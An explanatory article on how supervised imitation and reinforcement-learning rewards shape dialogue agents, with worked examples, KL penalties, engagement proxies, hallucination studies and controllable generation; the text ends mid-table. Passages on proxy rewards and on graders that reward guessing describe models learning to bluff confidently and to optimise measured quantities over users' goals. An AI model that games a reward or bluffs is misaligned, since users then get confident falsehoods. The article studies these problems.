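# Why goals are hard to specify for learning dialogue agents: supervised objectives and reinforcement learning rewards

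## How does a dialogue agent learn, and where does its goal enter?

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Examples include booking systems, customer-service bots, companions such as Microsoft's XiaoIce, and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most current agents produce their replies with a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to shape how it converses, using two main methods. In supervised learning, the model imitates recorded replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and receives a score for them. Both methods require developers to convey what a good conversation is, which has turned out to be hard.

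A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, $x$, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply $y$ is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

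Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the term policy for such a rule, which gives each possible reply a probability in each situation. Both kinds of training change the policy by changing $\theta$.

Suppose a user writes "I didn't get the job." and the training records contain three different replies to that message. Half of the replies are "I'm sorry", 30% are "What happened?", and 20% are something specific and helpful, such as an offer to go through the interview question by question. Real records are far messier, and a real model can produce any string of tokens, but with three replies we can do the arithmetic by hand.

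### Learning from recorded replies

Supervised learning adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the recorded replies high probability. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is the collection of recorded conversations and replies, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey on Dialogue Systems*, describe the neural chatbots of that decade in these terms: the model maximises the probability of the recorded response given the message. The formula has outlived those systems. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in September 2026, gives the same loss for current assistants. In practice developers leave the user's own words out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer users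 and not to predict them.

A recorded reply to which the model gave probability 1 would add nothing to the loss. At probability 0.2 it adds 1.61, and at 0.01 it adds 4.61. In the job example the lowest possible average comes from a policy that copies the recorded shares exactly:

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms.) Lambert shows why the loss cannot go lower. It is the sum of two terms. One is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the recorded replies are and which training cannot change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the recorded shares and the model's, which measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and reaches its minimum of zero only when they agree. A perfect imitator therefore says "I'm sorry" half the time, the same share as in the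 recorded replies.

Nothing in the formula refers to comfort or usefulness. The third reply has less influence than the first because fewer people wrote it. Short, safe replies that would fit almost any message are common in human records, and imitation reproduces them. A developer who prefers the helpful reply can favour it only by changing the data. If she deletes the other two replies from the records, minimising the same formula yields a policy that always gives the third, with a loss of zero. In supervised learning, then, developers set the goal by choosing whose replies to collect, which to keep, and how many of each to include. Often nobody writes this goal down, because training doesn't require it.

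### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning does without the recorded answer. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Nobody shows the thermostat the correct switch position. It begins by switching at random and, over many trials, arrives at a policy that collects more reward. For a dialogue agent the state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the reward is a number attached to that reply. The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

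$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The average is over conversations the policy would produce, not a fixed set of recorded ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose the three replies have rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The imitator gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, so its average reward is $0.1 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.49$. A policy that maximizes only the reward for this one reply always gives the third reply and gets 0.9.

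It gets there by many small steps. The simplest family of methods, policy gradients, samples a reply and then changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction that moves the parameters to make the sampled reply more likely. The factor in front determines the size of the step and whether it goes in that direction or the opposite one. In this factor, $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward. With $b = 0.49$, the factor is −0.29 for "I'm sorry", +0.21 for "What happened?" and +0.41 for the helpful reply. Each time the policy produces "I'm sorry", the update makes that reply slightly less likely. Supervised learning on the original records would change nothing at this point, because the imitator has already minimized its loss.

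The two objectives favour different policies here. A policy that gives the helpful reply 98% of the time and each of the others 1% earns a reward of 0.89, close to the maximum. Yet it models the data badly, with a cross-entropy loss on the records of 3.69 nats, more than three times the imitator's. Reinforcement learning can favour a reply that most people did not give, but someone must first assign each reply a number for how good it is.

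Reinforcement learning has two complications, which *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists among its differences from supervised learning. One is exploration. The update acts only on replies that the policy has produced, so a good reply with a probability of one in a million will hardly ever be rewarded. At 20%, the helpful reply turns up about once in five attempts, which is often enough for the policy to learn from it.

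The other is delay. In a conversation, the effect of a reply may show only several turns later, and the learner has to work out which earlier reply deserves the credit. Suppose that after "What happened?" the user explains, and the agent's next reply earns 0.9, whereas after the helpful reply the next one earns only 0.5. Without discounting, the two-turn totals are 1.6 and 1.4, so the best policy now asks the question. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is below one half, the best policy gives the helpful reply again. The goal therefore depends on how much weight later rewards get, as well as on the scores themselves. Lambert notes that the standard set-up for language models avoids this choice by giving one reward for one reply to one prompt, with no discount. This simplification is convenient, but odd for an agent meant to hold conversations.

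A pure maximiser also magnifies any mistake in the numbers. Had the developer scored "What happened?" at 0.91 instead of 0.7, the policy would ask that question every time and do nothing else. For this reason developers usually add a charge for moving away from the policy with which training began:

$$\max_\pi \;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

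With a KL penalty, training maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference is usually the model that supervised training produced, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes. A larger $\beta$ increases the penalty for a given divergence. According to Lambert, researchers applied KL penalties to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular.

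With the penalty, the best policy's probabilities are exactly the reference probabilities multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to 1. For the job example, with the imitator as the reference, this gives the following result.

| Policy | "I'm sorry" | "What happened?" | Specific, helpful reply | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 24% | 38% | 38% | 0.66 |
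| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 17% | 83% | 0.86 |
| Pure reward maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

In the second row, the question and the helpful reply are almost equally likely, even though the reply has a clearly higher reward, because more people in the records had asked the question. An agent trained with a KL penalty therefore gets its goal partly from the stated reward and partly from the data it imitated, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

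### Tasks, goals and proxies

Whether anyone can supply the rewards depends a good deal on what the conversation is for. Chen and colleagues divide dialogue systems into those that help a user complete a task, such as finding a product or booking a restaurant, and those that converse on open domains. In task-oriented dialogue, somebody can check whether the task succeeded. If the user wanted a table for four at seven, the booking record shows whether she got one. Open conversation, such as chat, advice or companionship, has no defined task to check. When a user writes "I didn't get the job," no record shows whether the reply helped. The user may feel better, apply somewhere else a month later, or close the window.

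A single conversation often mixes chit-chat with tasks. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that nearly 80% of utterances in an online shopping setting were chit-chat, and a sample dialogue in Gao and colleagues moves from a remark about the weekend to sales figures and then to booking a meeting.

When developers cannot measure the goal they want, they use a measurable proxy instead. Gao and colleagues define the state, action and reward for several kinds of agent, and their rewards show how much the choice of proxy matters. For a task-oriented agent, they propose rewarding a high rate of successful tasks and as few turns per session as possible. For a chatbot, they propose rewarding user engagement, measured as many turns per session, and they point out the tension between these two rewards. A long session is also not necessarily a good one. Someone who has just lost out on a job may keep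 typing because the agent is helping or because it keeps missing the point, and the number of turns can be the same in both cases.

Task success is also a proxy, since a booking can go through at a restaurant the user turns out to dislike. But a completed booking is a much closer proxy for the user getting what she wanted than a turn count is for a good conversation. In both cases, training optimizes the measured quantity, however closely it matches the goal.

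### How current assistants combine the two

Almost all current assistants go through more than one kind of training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the typical order as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and then alignment. In the alignment stage, developers use reinforcement learning or a substitute that adjusts the model directly on people's preferences.

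Pre-training applies the prediction objective described above to enormous collections of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is bad at conversation. In Lambert's illustration, a model at this stage may answer "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on conversational replies, and it answers "Paris". Most of the deliberate examples are used at this stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a recent model, supervised fine-tuning is the first stage after pre-training, and multi-turn dialogue is one of many kinds of training data, along with mathematics, coding, role-play and safety.

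The job example suggests that reinforcement learning comes after imitation because imitation makes decent replies likely enough for sampling to find them. Imitation also supplies the reference policy for the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues recommended this order in 2018 for a more practical reason. Learning from live users is expensive, so an agent should be reasonably good before it starts.

The balance between the stages of training has shifted over time. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation, 33,000 prompts with ranked replies to train a reward model (which predicts which reply people would prefer), and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation and a million preference pairs, followed by a small reinforcement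 learning stage on about 10,000 prompts. Since then, reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computation.

The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, went through imitation and then reinforcement twice. The second round of imitation used the model's own best outputs. Lambert reports that some recipes from 2026 involve training separate specialist models, for example in coding or mathematics, and then merging their skills into one final model.

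Companies with closed models publish less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that training after pre-training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution, and that paid workers' tasks include selecting preferred replies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says that the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer. Neither statement reveals what score, if any, a reply to "I didn't get the job." would receive. The DeepSeek recipe is more open. In its last stage, as Lambert describes it, the reward comes from checking the answer for reasoning problems and from reward models trained on preferences for general requests, which have no answer to check.

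## Why is imitating human replies not the same as conversing well?

If a thousand considerate friends heard "I didn't get the job," they might send several hundred different replies, most of them fine. A good imitator reproduces that variety in the recorded proportions, even though an agent can send only one reply.

### How a dull reply wins

Suppose people often ask "What should I do this weekend?" and 10% of the recorded replies are "I don't know." The other 90% are useful, specific suggestions, but they are split among thirty wordings at 3% each, so the most likely single reply is the dull "I don't know." Poor understanding makes this worse. A model that can't distinguish users who live in a city from those who live by the sea has to spread its suggestions over perhaps sixty wordings at 1.5% each, while "I don't know" stays at 10% because it fits both cases.

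How often users see "I don't know" depends on how the program picks a reply. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it sends "I don't know" one time in ten, as people did. If it always picks the most likely reply, it sends "I don't know" every time. Neural chatbots of the mid-2010s often came close to this because they used beam search, which builds replies token by token, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies at each step, and ends with a list of highly probable complete ones.

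Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, measured how often a network trained on film subtitles gave stock replies. "I don't know" occurred in 0.45% of the training sentences, which is a lot for one phrase. Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's output. Its top-ranked reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", and actual ages such as "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. The network gave stock replies more often as messages became more complex.

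Their repair was to prefer replies that the message makes more likely than they would otherwise be:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big\{\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)\big\}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the reply given the message, $p(y)$ is its probability across all messages, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for replies that are common overall. With $\lambda = 1$, the formula measures the mutual information between this message and this reply. In the weekend example, suppose "I don't know" makes up 5% of replies to all messages and "Try the night market" makes up 0.01%. At $\lambda = 1$, the scores are $\ln(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.69$ and $\ln(0.03/0.0001) \approx 5.70$. The specific reply scores higher at any $\lambda$ above about 0.2.

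The penalty pushed the network towards ungrammatical sentences, because fluent phrases are common too. Li and colleagues had to restrict it to the first few words of a reply. They also tried a version that re-ranks a list of candidates from beam search, partly by how well a second, reversed model can predict the message from the reply. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) points out that this version requires developers to train the extra model and works only if the list already contains some varied replies. Both versions still trained the networks with ordinary cross-entropy and used the new formula only to choose what to send.

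On Twitter conversations, re-ranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred its replies to the baseline's by a modest but statistically significant margin. However, they had been told to favour replies that were specific to the message, so they were applying much the same standard as the formula. A specific reply is also not necessarily a good one. To the message "I'm losing my grip," the baseline network replied "I don't know what you are talking about," and the network with the mutual-information penalty replied "I'm the only one in the world." The second reply is livelier, but it offers little help.

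### The next reply and the rest of the conversation

Even a varied and relevant reply may do nothing to advance the conversation. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) described an early chatbot trained to imitate human replies and said they were optimising "the wrong objective function". They wrote that people converse for longer-term purposes and to exchange information, whereas their network learned only to predict the next step.

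One of their networks learned from the chat logs of an IT helpdesk. In one sample session, it guided a user with a faulty remote connection through questions and instructions until the connection worked. In another, it wrote that it would try connecting to the user's machine, and then wrote "its done". The network could only produce text, so it had not connected to anything. Human technicians had typed lines like that while doing the work, but the loss measured only how well the network predicted their text.

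A second network, trained on film subtitles, said it was a lawyer when the user asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when the user asked what it did. Vinyals and Le attributed this to the simplicity of the model and the data. The inconsistency is easy to understand, because the network was trained on pairs of adjacent lines and was not penalised for contradicting something from three lines back.

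Supervised learning does not inherently produce such contradictions, however. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of its replies, each given everything before it. A model that predicted every next reply perfectly from the full history would therefore produce conversations just like the recorded ones, in which people rarely contradict themselves about facts such as their profession. A longer history and a better model should make these contradictions less common.

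Records of human conversations do not indicate which conversations were worth having. They include exchanges in which a technician wasted an hour or a friend said the wrong thing, and training gives the replies in those exchanges the same weight as the replies in exchanges that helped. The conversation history also comes entirely from people during training, whereas half of it comes from the model during use, so an odd reply early on can lead the conversation into situations the records hardly cover.

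Google's chatbot Meena may be an example of this second problem. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a third of test conversations with Meena's basic version contained repetition towards the end. In one, a user asks about travel, and Meena answers that it would love to go to Japan. It then keeps sending almost the same sentence, even after the user accuses it of lying. Each of these sentences would be an acceptable answer to a question about travel. The developers removed most of the repetition with a hand-written rule that discards any candidate reply that shares a long sequence of words with an earlier turn.

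By this time the complaint was familiar. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation, lists training on single turns as a separate failing of neural chatbots, alongside dull replies and the lack of a coherent persona. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that the model would ideally ask a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous, but that it usually guessed. The benefit of asking comes only a turn later, as in the job example, where "What happened?" was the better reply once the next turn counted. ChatGPT was trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, but its reward model had learned from rankings of alternative versions of a single message, so the reward reflected later turns about as little as the imitation loss did.

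### What the writer knew and what the model knows

The same post contains a different objection to imitation, which applies even to a single, perfectly written reply. ChatGPT sometimes produced plausible but false answers, and OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth at the time. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. And supervised training misled the model, because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" and not on what the human demonstrator knows.

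Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains this last reason, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose a demonstrator writes correct answers to a hundred factual questions, and the model already knows the answers to seventy of them. Training on those seventy teaches the model to use what it knows, as intended. Training on the other thirty pushes it to give answers it has no basis for. At best, it memorises thirty facts. If it generalises, it learns to make confident, specific statements when it doesn't know the answer.

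The demonstrator doesn't know which thirty questions she should answer with "I don't know". If she guesses, she will sometimes teach the model to give that reply to questions it could have answered correctly. Goldberg notes that the same problem arises when developers train one model on another's answers, since the two models will have learned different facts.

Goldberg applies the argument only to requests for knowledge, not to creative writing or to tasks such as summarising a supplied text. But a similar problem arises in ordinary chat. One of Meena's candidate replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" is that it moved to Hawaii a year ago and is studying marine biology. People who write such things online are usually describing their own lives, whereas a model that imitates them produces the same sentences without having had the experiences.

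Goldberg therefore thinks that knowledge-seeking questions require reinforcement learning. A model that makes things up will usually be wrong, get low scores and learn to stop. He suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strong penalty for a false answer, but admits that these values are hard to get right.

In the comments under his note, one reader argued that fine-tuning a whole network also changes the information it stores, so the model might simply learn the thirty new answers as facts. Another pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised model made things up less often than the model further trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that this held only for the largest model, and by a small margin. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the rate of false statements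 and later raised it, which doesn't fully support either side. The mechanism Schulman described seems real. Goldberg's "must" is harder to defend, especially since his remedy needs a source of truth for scoring answers, which OpenAI said it lacked.

A more general result came from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers. (To hallucinate, in this field, is to produce a plausible falsehood.) They asked what happens in pre-training if every sentence in the data is true. Their proof compares two jobs, producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the second job after a fashion: call a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Test this classifier on a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. The model's rate of producing errors then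 satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, that is, how far its probabilities are from matching actual frequencies. For somebody's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is tiny. Cross-entropy training keeps $\delta$ small too, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the first term. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a particular date can't tell it from the others, and it will produce false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays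 wrong.

Such a model doesn't learn to say "I don't know" when it can't predict an answer, because favoring that reply increases the loss when the person who wrote the record knew the answer. Suppose a record states a date the model has no way of predicting. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the record adds $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$ nats to the loss. If it puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates, the record adds about 10.5 nats.

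Later training could correct this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

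*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that reward models inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people whose judgements they are trained on. So training on a reward score can teach a model to bluff, just as imitation can. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy when it had only been trained to imitate text, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

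### What scale and better data have repaired

A common argument against imitation is that supervised learning penalizes the model for any wording other than the demonstrator's, even though many wordings would do. Goldberg found this argument intuitive but unconvincing, because supervised learning seemed to work very well in practice. Meena is probably the best evidence for his view from open-ended conversation.

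The chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Its developers tracked its perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per token, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The best version reached 10.2. People also chatted with the bot and judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The bot's score was the average of the two percentages. Asking both questions matters because a trivial bot that always said "I don't know" or "ok" made sense 70% of the time in a test on fixed conversations, but it was never specific, so its score was 35%.

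| Speaker | Average of sensible and specific replies, in free chat |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, with adjusted sampling and filters | 79% |
| Meena, trained network alone | 72% |
| Mitsuku and Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in this score ($R^2 = 0.93$). The better a version predicted what people would say, the better it conversed by this measure. This result would be very surprising if the loss had little to do with good conversation.

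The result still depends on what was measured. The two questions were meant to capture human-likeness, which an imitator should be best at. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out empathy. XiaoIce came last, though volunteers reported that its replies showed empathy and personality, and the developers caution that the comparison was not quite fair to it. Someone who has been turned down for a job might well prefer the bot with the lower score.

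Meena's results also help explain why earlier systems gave dull replies. With beam search, even the best network answered "Why do you like the ocean?" with near-copies of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." When the program drew twenty candidates at random and sent the most likely of them, its replies were varied and detailed. With 400 candidates, which brings the choice closer to the most likely reply overall, the replies made less sense. Li and colleagues had considered random sampling in 2015, but thought it better to find a proper objective than to add noise to an inadequate one. Five years later, random sampling worked well with Meena, which was a much better imitator. The dull replies had come partly from weak models and partly from sending the most likely reply, and less from the loss than the early work suggested.

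*LIMA* (2023) argues for better data. It proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training only teaches it which style to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough. *LIMA* describes a set of 1,000 varied prompts with replies that share the style of a helpful assistant. The model was LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). In a human comparison that an expert cites in *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated its replies as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The supervised loss was unchanged, so the goal was specified almost entirely through the choice of examples.

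It is less clear how much those examples taught. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on the LIMA set with models trained on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models gave far more correct answers. Yet when GPT-4o judged the replies to the mathematics questions, it preferred those of the LIMA-style model, many of which were wrong. A thousand good examples can evidently teach a model to sound like a good assistant. A judge can check a reply to a question with a right answer, but has to judge a reply to "I didn't get the job." mostly by its style.

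More recent work suggests that better models fix only some false answers. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues class V3's error as a weakness of the model. But reasoning can't recover a rare fact, such as a birthday, that was never in the training data. V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, though the prompt had told it to answer only if it knew.

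Researchers disagree about whether the remaining hallucinations can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a system would be a poor companion, but it shows that a model can avoid errors if it is allowed to abstain. The *SHS* paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. These models therefore often have a usable signal of their own uncertainty, but training has not rewarded them for acting on it.

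The models of 2015 drew a third of all their replies from four phrases. Later models are not dull in this way, but variety may still bring some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work, some of it from 2025, which finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or miss some valid ones.

Focusing on the next reply rather than the whole conversation is the hardest of these problems to fix with scale. More data of the same kind adds unhelpful conversations along with helpful ones, so someone still has to judge how the conversations went, either to choose which ones to train on or to provide a reward.

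## Can one supervised target hold every quality a good conversation needs?

A developer who has time to read the records and keep only the replies she likes still has to decide what makes a reply good. A good reply to "I didn't get the job." should be kind, concern this user and this job, contain nothing false, give the user something to respond to, and stop before it turns into a lecture. Most recorded replies have one or two of these qualities. If each of the five appeared in half of all replies, independently of the others, only one reply in 32 would have them all.

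The qualities also conflict with each other. A detailed answer about interview technique leaves less room for sympathy, and an honest one may hurt. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when a user asks for something dangerous. The right amount of each quality also depends on the conversation. Three questions in a row feel attentive to someone who wants to talk and intrusive to someone who doesn't. So the developer can't just collect replies that have as much of every quality as possible.

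### Adjusting one quality at a time

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured some of these trade-offs. The researchers started with a small neural network that imitated conversations from PersonaChat, where pairs of paid online workers play characters with a few set traits, such as being left-handed, and try to get to know each other. They then made four features of the network's replies adjustable: repetition, specificity, relatedness to the user's last message, and how often it asked questions.

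One of their methods, conditional training, keeps supervised learning and adds a label. A program marks every recorded reply for the feature in question, for example by checking for a question mark. The network then learns to predict the reply from the conversation $x$ and a control value $z$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the reply, with $z$ as an extra input. To control how often the bot asks questions, See and colleagues sorted the training examples into eleven groups, with no questions in group 0, 30% in group 3 and only questions in group 10. Setting $z = 3$ for a whole conversation makes the bot ask a question in roughly three turns out of ten. The network still selects those turns based on the conversation.

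Their other method, weighted decoding, leaves the trained network alone and changes how the program picks words. Each candidate for the next word, $v$, receives the score

$$\log P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(v)$$

and the program adds this to the score of the words already chosen. Each $f_i$ measures some feature of the word, such as how rare it is, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight the developer gives that feature. The 2015 penalty on common replies worked on much the same principle.

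Weighted decoding can force almost any feature into the output, sometimes making it less coherent. When a user mentioned studying law, the network's unadjusted reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3 on rare words, the reply also included a question about how long the user had been studying. At 7, it included a claim to have a degree in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". At 10, it contained fragments of several languages.

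Conditional training seldom went wrong like this, because the network had learned from real replies at every setting. But it could learn only the contrasts present in its training conversations. People in PersonaChat rarely repeat themselves, so the network saw too few repetitive replies to learn what a repetition label meant. It also failed to learn a label for relatedness, which depends on the message and the reply together. See and colleagues had to control both qualities with weighted decoding.

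They tested 28 configurations. For each one, over 100 crowdworkers chatted with the bot for six turns and then rated eight aspects of the conversation: engagingness, interestingness, inquisitiveness, listening, fluency, making sense, humanness and avoiding repetition. Nearly all the ratings used a scale from 1 to 4.

Reducing repetition raised all eight ratings. With beam search, 47% of the word pairs in the original network's replies had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with 5% in the human records. Penalising such pairs and repeated words raised engagingness from 2.35 to 2.89. Changing the number of questions had more mixed effects, as these average ratings show.

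| Turns with a question | Engagingness | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its turns, and the best listener did so in 48.9%. People in the recorded human conversations asked one in 28.8% of theirs. A bot that imitated people perfectly would therefore have asked questions less than half as often as the version people most enjoyed talking to. A developer who wanted both the most engaging bot and the best listener would have had to choose one.

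The exact percentages are uncertain because individual ratings varied widely. With about 100 judges per version, the gap between 3.07 and 2.88 is only about one and a half times its standard error. The participants had also been told to get to know each other, and See and colleagues warn that people might tolerate constant questions less in ordinary social life. Human partners scored 3.31 for engagingness, higher than any version of the bot, so asking often is not the only way to be engaging. Questions may help more when a bot's own statements are dull.

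### When one setting moves another

The controls also interfered with each other. With conditional training alone, the "always ask" setting produced questions in 97.72% of turns. When See and colleagues added the repetition penalty, the figure fell to 79.67%. The penalty discouraged the bot from reusing any pair of adjacent words from its earlier turns. Questions depend on a few such pairs, including "do you" and "what is", so after the bot had asked several questions, the penalty discouraged the ordinary ways of starting another.

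The developers fixed this by ignoring repeated word pairs while the program wrote candidate replies and penalising them only when it ranked the finished candidates. Questions then appeared in 99.54% of turns, but the share of repeated word pairs rose from 1.27% to 7.64%, above the human level. The developers could have nearly constant questions or very little repetition, but not both. Each goal sounds reasonable on its own, and the conflict isn't apparent from the wording of either.

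A similar side effect came from the training data. As See and colleagues raised the specificity setting in conditional training from lowest to highest, the share of turns with a question fell from 49% to 8.5%, though the setting was meant to control only specificity. In PersonaChat, replies with many rare words are probably more often statements, so the network learned the two features together. Selecting recorded replies for one quality also selects for whatever tends to come with it.

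See and colleagues also disagreed with the crowdworkers about what counted as an improvement. Before the main test, they read 100 replies and concluded that a moderate relatedness setting made the bot less likely to ignore the user. The crowdworkers rated the bot as a slightly worse listener at that setting than with no adjustment. The bot also used rarer words and made a little less sense at that setting, and See and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers minded this more than the researchers did.

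They never tested question-asking and specificity together because they lacked the time and money. Four features with five settings each give 625 combinations, which would take 62,500 conversations at 100 judges per combination. Testing them all would find the best fixed settings for one small network and one kind of chat, and a better network would presumably need different settings.

### Mixing examples of separate skills

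Another approach is to gather examples of each quality separately and train on all of them. Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) did this in *Can You Put it All Together* with three datasets. In an extension of PersonaChat, people talk about themselves. In Wizard of Wikipedia, people discuss a topic in depth with the help of encyclopedia articles. In EmpatheticDialogues, one person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with understanding. Their model chose its replies from the human replies in its training data instead of writing new ones.

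A model trained on a simple mix of the collections learned to keep the skills apart, because it could tell from the format which collection a conversation came from. PersonaChat conversations come with a description of a character, and Wizard of Wikipedia conversations come with a topic. Every test conversation included a character description, so the model took 64.4% of its replies from PersonaChat and only 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. When Smith and colleagues added a character description and a topic to every training conversation, the model took 38.9% of its replies from PersonaChat, 29.4% from Wizard of Wikipedia and 31.6% from EmpatheticDialogues.

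They also collected about 5,000 conversations in which workers tried to be knowledgeable, empathetic and personal as the moment required. They built a two-stage system with a classifier that reads the conversation on each turn and decides which of three single-skill models should answer. People chatted with each system and rated it from 1 to 5. The overall score measures how much they would like to have a long conversation with it.

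| Training | Knowledge | Empathy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat only | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia only | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| EmpatheticDialogues only | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
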